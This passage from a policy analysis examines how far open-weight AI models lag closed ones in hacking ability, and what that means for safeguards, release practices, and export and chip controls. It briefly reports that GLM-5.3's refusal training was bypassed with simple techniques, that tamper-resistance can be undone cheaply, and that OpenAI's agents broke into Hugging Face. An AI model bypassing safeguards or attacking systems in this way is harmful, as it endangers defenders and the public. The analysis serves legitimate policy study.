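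Delangue's argument is strongest for defenders without special access to closed models. Anthropic now offers vetted security teams three levels of access with reduced safeguards, but they have to apply, and the first level still blocked 46 of the 50 tasks in Anthropic's test of multi-stage attacks. The second level, for authorised penetration testers, blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. A small company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply. The company can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission and keep sensitive records on its own machines.

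In terms of the protection formula, Delangue argues that the harm avoided each month is small or even negative, because restricting a capability also keeps it from people who would use it for defence. If he is right, a short lag is desirable.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His main reason is that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Evidence from Glasswing and Firefox mostly supports him. Finding flaws has become fast and cheap, but fixing them and delivering the fixes still depend on overworked people and release schedules. Hugging Face is also a poor stand-in for a hospital because it employs many AI specialists.

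The speed of attackers doesn't settle the matter, however, because defenders will face models like GLM-5.3 whether or not they use them. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from malicious users unwinnable, and argues that governments should put less weight on guardrails and more on strengthening computer systems. That goes further than the evidence requires. Safeguards that delay misuse by a few months are useful even if they don't last, and governments can strengthen their systems during those months. But the commentary is right that governments can't wait for safeguards to fail before starting that work.

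### When a rival releases the same capability without safeguards

A closed developer may also ask whether to keep strict safeguards once an open-weight model offers the same capability without them. Safeguards annoy legitimate customers and cost money to run, while a blocked attacker can download the open model instead. The argument for relaxing them rests on marginal risk, the extra harm that one company's decision adds to what would happen anyway.

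Several developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks, which set out the protections required for models of a given capability. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

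Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 had a more general provision, under which the company's adoption of the protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may set different conditions.

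Clauses of this kind make the lag matter directly to closed developers, because a rival's release can trigger the clauses sooner when the lag is shorter. They should apply only to the capability that the open-weight model has reached. GLM-5.3 might support a case for relaxing safeguards on a closed model about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which can complete long attacks that no open-weight model is known to have managed.

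Deciding whether two models are comparable takes a lot of judgement. GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview on exploit building, but no test has shown that it was as good at long attacks. Its score on one benchmark also rose from 4% to 52% when Japan's AI safety institute corrected the settings. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could choose the test on which its rival did best, so an outside body such as AISI or CAISI would be a better judge than the company.

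Even when an open-weight model matches a closed one, weakening the closed model's safeguards adds some risk. A closed service is easier to use than a very large downloaded model, and its safeguards stop people who lack the money or skill to switch. One company's use of its clause could also lead to another's. If the first weakens its safeguards because of an open-weight release, a second could cite that decision to justify doing the same, and the public would lose protection that neither company had to give up.

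In October, a week after publishing its findings on GLM-5.3, Anthropic expanded access with reduced safeguards for security professionals it had vetted, but continued to block the same work for everyone else.

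## What the lag means for release and export rules

A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of open-weight models has to act before a developer publishes the weights. It can set conditions on the release or try to limit what the developer can build. The time either approach gains depends on the lag.

### Why a release can't be undone

About a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, people had downloaded the weights 94,403 times, according to the Italian site noze's *GLM-5.3*. They had also downloaded an outside group's compressed version, which runs on cheaper hardware, 74,544 times. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, later showed 410,074 downloads in a month. Many of these were probably repeat downloads, but many copies would have remained even if Z.ai had deleted the files in the first week. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*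 points out that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread and that a developer can offer a safer replacement, but someone who wants the dangerous version will keep it.

A developer that delays releasing a model's weights can still release them later, which matters because a release can't be undone and early tests can be badly wrong. A regulator that relied on the Japanese institute's first, faulty test of GLM-5.3 would have approved the model as less dangerous than its predecessor.

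### What developers can do before release

AISI's safeguards researchers think filtering the training data and auditing with full access to the weights are especially important for open-weight models.

In work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, UK AISI found that filtering training data could be more than ten times as effective as defences added after training at resisting attempts to retrain the model for harm. Filtering did not significantly reduce the model's performance. Developers can also try to make a finished model resist tampering, but an attacker can undo current methods within minutes using a few dozen training examples.

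Filtering training data would probably have done little to limit GLM-5.3's new hacking skill, which came mostly from practice during post-training. A developer worried about hacking would have to limit that practice as well as filter the data, and the model might lose some ordinary coding ability as a result.

A full-access audit tests what an attacker could turn the model into. The auditor retrains the model for harm and measures the result, because prompting the released version can't reveal what further training would add. The auditor's budget limits what the audit can find. Before GLM-5.2's release, an auditor would have had to repeat much of Z.ai's later post-training to predict GLM-5.3's gains in exploit building.

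Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with vetted partners or a monitored service and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming happens. This gives defenders some of the benefit early and lets the developer stop before the weights are public. It works best when the developer hasn't promised a date for publishing them.

No agreed standard exists for choosing among these measures. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, several of them from AISI, set out 16 unsolved problems and found little research on safety tools made for open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly, and proposed tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment.

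### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners got access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to their knowledge this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying an open release (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). The weights appeared on 25 August, according to noze, and Z.ai announced them on 28 August, so the delay was 11 to 14 days.

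Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights was about a tenth of the time the model took to catch up with Mythos Preview on exploit building. Reviewers were checking about 20 of Anthropic's vulnerability reports a day that autumn, so two weeks gave them time to check about 280 more. The delay also did little to make the released copies safer. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these don't carry over when someone runs the weights on their own computer. It had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, but Anthropic later got past its safeguards with simple techniques. Because Z.ai had named the release date before the review began, the two weeks look more like notice to defenders than time to decide whether to release the model.

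The licence for GLM-5.3 lets most people use the model almost without conditions. More unusually, it requires a company that hosts the model for others to pass a Z.ai security review first if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion a year. The clause covers the largest cloud companies, which probably already have the best monitoring, but not small hosts. The licence for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that people downloaded almost five times as often in the first week, has no such clause.

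Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August in *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that open-weight models were already only a few months behind on cyber, and that the next one seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The post doesn't name GLM-5.3 but links to it, as The Next Web noted in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. Brockman didn't ask Z.ai to keep the weights private. He advised other organisations to give their security teams AI agents and work through their backlogs of known flaws immediately. OpenAI sells such agents, so it stood to gain from this advice. The incident that prompted the post also involved closed models, as OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

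Z.ai defended the release by saying that an open world needs an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical, and it launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)). These are good reasons to give defenders access but weaker reasons to publish the weights, because Z.ai can run a scanning service without publishing them. The better argument for publishing is that some defenders can't get help elsewhere, as Hugging Face found when leading American models refused to help during its breach.

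### Comparing a release with models people can already download

A rule could use the state of open-weight models to decide which new releases need a review. The simplest version looks at what the new model would add:

*added capability = score of the planned release − score of the best open-weight model already available*

If a new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than one already released, blocking it would protect hardly anyone, because attackers could use the older model. The measured difference depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Kimi K3, so a rule based on general ability would not have triggered a review. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, a gap of roughly 160 points on CAISI's scale, which would have triggered a review under a rule based on exploit building.

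It also matters which models a new release is compared with. Mythos 5, a closed model, scored 78.0% on the same test, so a developer could argue that GLM-5.3 added nothing new. The American telecommunications agency NTIA noted in its review of open models that nobody knew how the risk from jailbreaking a future closed model compared with the risk from augmenting an open one. Comparing a new open model with those already available to download is safer, because the developer of a closed model can still fix a jailbreak, ban a user or withdraw the model.

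Even with the right test and baseline, the rule could miss a large increase in capability spread over several releases. Suppose regulators ignore any increase of less than 50 points on CAISI's scale, where 50 points multiplies the odds of success by 1.33. Five releases in a row could each stay just under that limit and together add almost 250 points, about the size of the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. A rule of this kind therefore also needs a fixed capability limit that triggers a review, however small the latest increase.

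Another design sets the threshold for closed models at the level of the best open-weight model and raises it whenever that level rises. The lag then determines how many models the rule covers. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic recently released a new model every 51 days on average. About six of their models would be above the threshold with a lag of ten months, and two or three with a lag of 4.3 months.

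Loosening a rule as open-weight models improve makes sense if the rule is meant to keep a capability scarce, since there is no point in restricting something that anyone can download. It makes much less sense for rules on testing or incident reporting, because the public faces more risk as those models improve.

### Export controls on closed models

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so its threshold would have risen as more powerful open models were released.

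The rule had little chance to work. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). The Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it.

The lag is the main argument against export controls on closed weights. Closed developers already guard their weights, so the controls mostly stop them from placing copies in foreign data centres. Even if the controls worked perfectly, a foreign user who wanted a particular capability would only have to wait until an open-weight model had it. For exploit building at the level of Mythos Preview, the wait was four to five months.

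The argument for controls is that even a delay of a few months can be worth having. Each new closed model brings a new delay, so a rival that depends on open-weight models stays behind for as long as the controls last. At AISI's faster estimate of progress, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle cyber tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those open-weight models can handle. That could matter a great deal between two militaries or intelligence services. It matters less to a ransomware gang looking for targets that haven't fixed old flaws, since a model several months behind may be all it needs. The argument also holds only if the rival can't build strong models itself, and China clearly can.

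The Commerce Department went much further than the 2025 rule on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even a foreign employee working in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. For years it had also advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A customer sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

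On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the directive (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). The restrictions lasted 18 days.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to subscribers the day after the restrictions began, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes, and published the weights three days later. While Anthropic's customers had no access to its best models, anyone could download a model about four months behind on short cyber tasks. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that access to hacking agents near the frontier was spreading just as governments began to regulate the frontier, and that eight high-end chips were enough to run one privately. In July, PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models*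 (2026) reported that the restrictions were increasing companies' interest in open alternatives. A control on closed models can therefore help the competitors it doesn't cover, and it may shorten the lag if the extra customers help those competitors pay for their next models.

Controls on published weights would be harder still. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers cannot control who uses a model once they have published it, so export rules can work only at earlier chokepoints. According to an analysis in Just Security, controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity, and would do little about domestic misuse. An American ban on releasing open weights would also leave the lag unchanged at present, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

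### Chip controls as a way to lengthen the lag

Limits on chips apply earlier, while a developer is still training its model. The US bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the US issued a rule on 16 November 2026 against getting round the ban by renting chips in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba, among other countries, must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require extra case-by-case licensing.

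In July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called chip controls the most direct way to stop an authoritarian government from overtaking the US in AI. He argued that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the US without American chips. The controls would also indirectly help limit misuse, by holding back models whose developers are beyond the reach of American law. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, though the company has long supported chip controls.

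The formula used earlier to convert savings from distillation into months gives a rough idea of what the controls might achieve. Suppose the compute that a Chinese developer can effectively bring to bear, counting better methods, would otherwise grow twelvefold a year. If controls halve it, the delay is

*12 × ln 2 / ln 12 = 3.3 months*

Such a one-time cut in a developer's compute would nearly double a four-month lag. Controls that instead slowed the yearly growth of compute would make the lag longer every year. Both results assume that compute is what limits the developer's progress.

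GLM-5.3 casts some doubt on that assumption. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the original GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Z.ai says the same of GLM-5.2 (Particle.news' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.2 Open-Weight Model Trained on Huawei Chips*). GLM-5.3, which did best on cyber among the open-weight models in CAISI's September assessment, has the same base model, so it too may have relied little on Nvidia hardware. Outsiders haven't confirmed this, and Z.ai has an interest in saying it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that impose serious costs without achieving their aims.

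Still, the Huawei claim doesn't show that the controls have failed, because Z.ai might have been level with the closed leaders if it could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it wanted. The large difference in compute between American and Chinese developers suggests that the controls do slow Chinese companies down. But a developer can greatly improve one dangerous skill in two months by further training an existing model, so chip controls will probably lengthen the general lag more reliably than the cyber lag. November's rule also can't affect models that developers have already trained, and it will take months to affect new ones.

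### How current rules treat open-weight models

According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), many AI rules do not yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, though the EU's AI Act is a notable exception. The American testing framework also distinguishes them.

| Rule | Main coverage | Treatment of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks | Excluded |
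| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing systemic risk | Exempt from some duties if open-source, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No exemption |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | No exemption |

The US framework comes from an executive order of 2 June, which told agencies to set up voluntary reviews of the most capable models (Pillsbury). The White House hasn't published the framework. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it leaves out open models and contains a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this excludes Chinese models, the ones that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer, AI principal at Monument Advocacy, told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework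 means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. An unnamed source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which China doesn't care about.

Officials told companies in August that they were considering whether to add open-weight models to the American framework, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that they should, since a developer ought to reduce a model's risks whether or not it publishes the weights. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepts that China would have to take part for this to work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) also favours regulating models by capability and risk rather than openness, but warns that restricting access may benefit large AI companies. Since the most capable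 open-weight models are Chinese, adding them to the framework would change little without Chinese cooperation.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5 on general benchmarks within six months, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is a little over half the European threshold and about one-seventeenth of California's. Newer Chinese models are probably closer, but a fixed compute threshold will tend to miss developers who catch up using little compute, as many open-weight developers do. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) also found significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with the cyber risks of open-weight models.

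The UK has no dedicated AI law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, and indicated that it should come before a British bill. Putting the agreement first makes some sense for open-weight models, because the developers whose models determine the lag are outside British jurisdiction. This order also means AISI's estimates inform British policy without triggering any legal duty.

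The US government has also considered acting against Chinese open-weight models more directly. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". More than 230 technology companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in a letter opposing broad restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic had not signed when ComplexDiscovery described the letter. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation (Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

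In November, officials were discussing a milder measure that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb would have to do so because its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)). Chinese developers might lose some customers, but attackers could still get the weights just as easily. Amodei made the same objection to banning American businesses from using the models, since legitimate businesses are not the most likely to misuse them.

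### China's draft controls and a halt to open releases

China's rules could affect the lag more than anything now under discussion in Washington. Stanford researcher Graham Webster told The Next Web that China's existing AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. But on 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters.

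According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports. They cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps and APIs. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

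The exemption protects only models that people can already download, so even a simplified licence could give Beijing a chance to delay or refuse a new model's first release. It is doubtful that Beijing would want to, because Xi Jinping has backed open weights and free models help Chinese companies win users abroad. An article in Just Security warns that if the US shut down its own open-weight development, the worldwide spread of open AI would shift towards Chinese models. That prospect gives China a reason to keep releasing them.

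Raschka's December figures give a rough estimate of how the general lag would change if China did stop all open releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available, and on 3 December it was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The lag would grow by a day each day until another open-weight model matched Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American open-weight models stayed 177 days behind, one of them would do so in late February 2027. By then the lag would have grown from 3.1 months to 5.8, and it would probably stay near six months afterwards.

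A halt would therefore nearly double the general lag. The effect on the cyber lag could be larger, because Z.ai trained its models specifically to find vulnerabilities and American open-weight developers might choose not to. But Chinese developers would keep building models in private, so the extra months would protect the public from misuse of downloaded weights without slowing the Chinese state.
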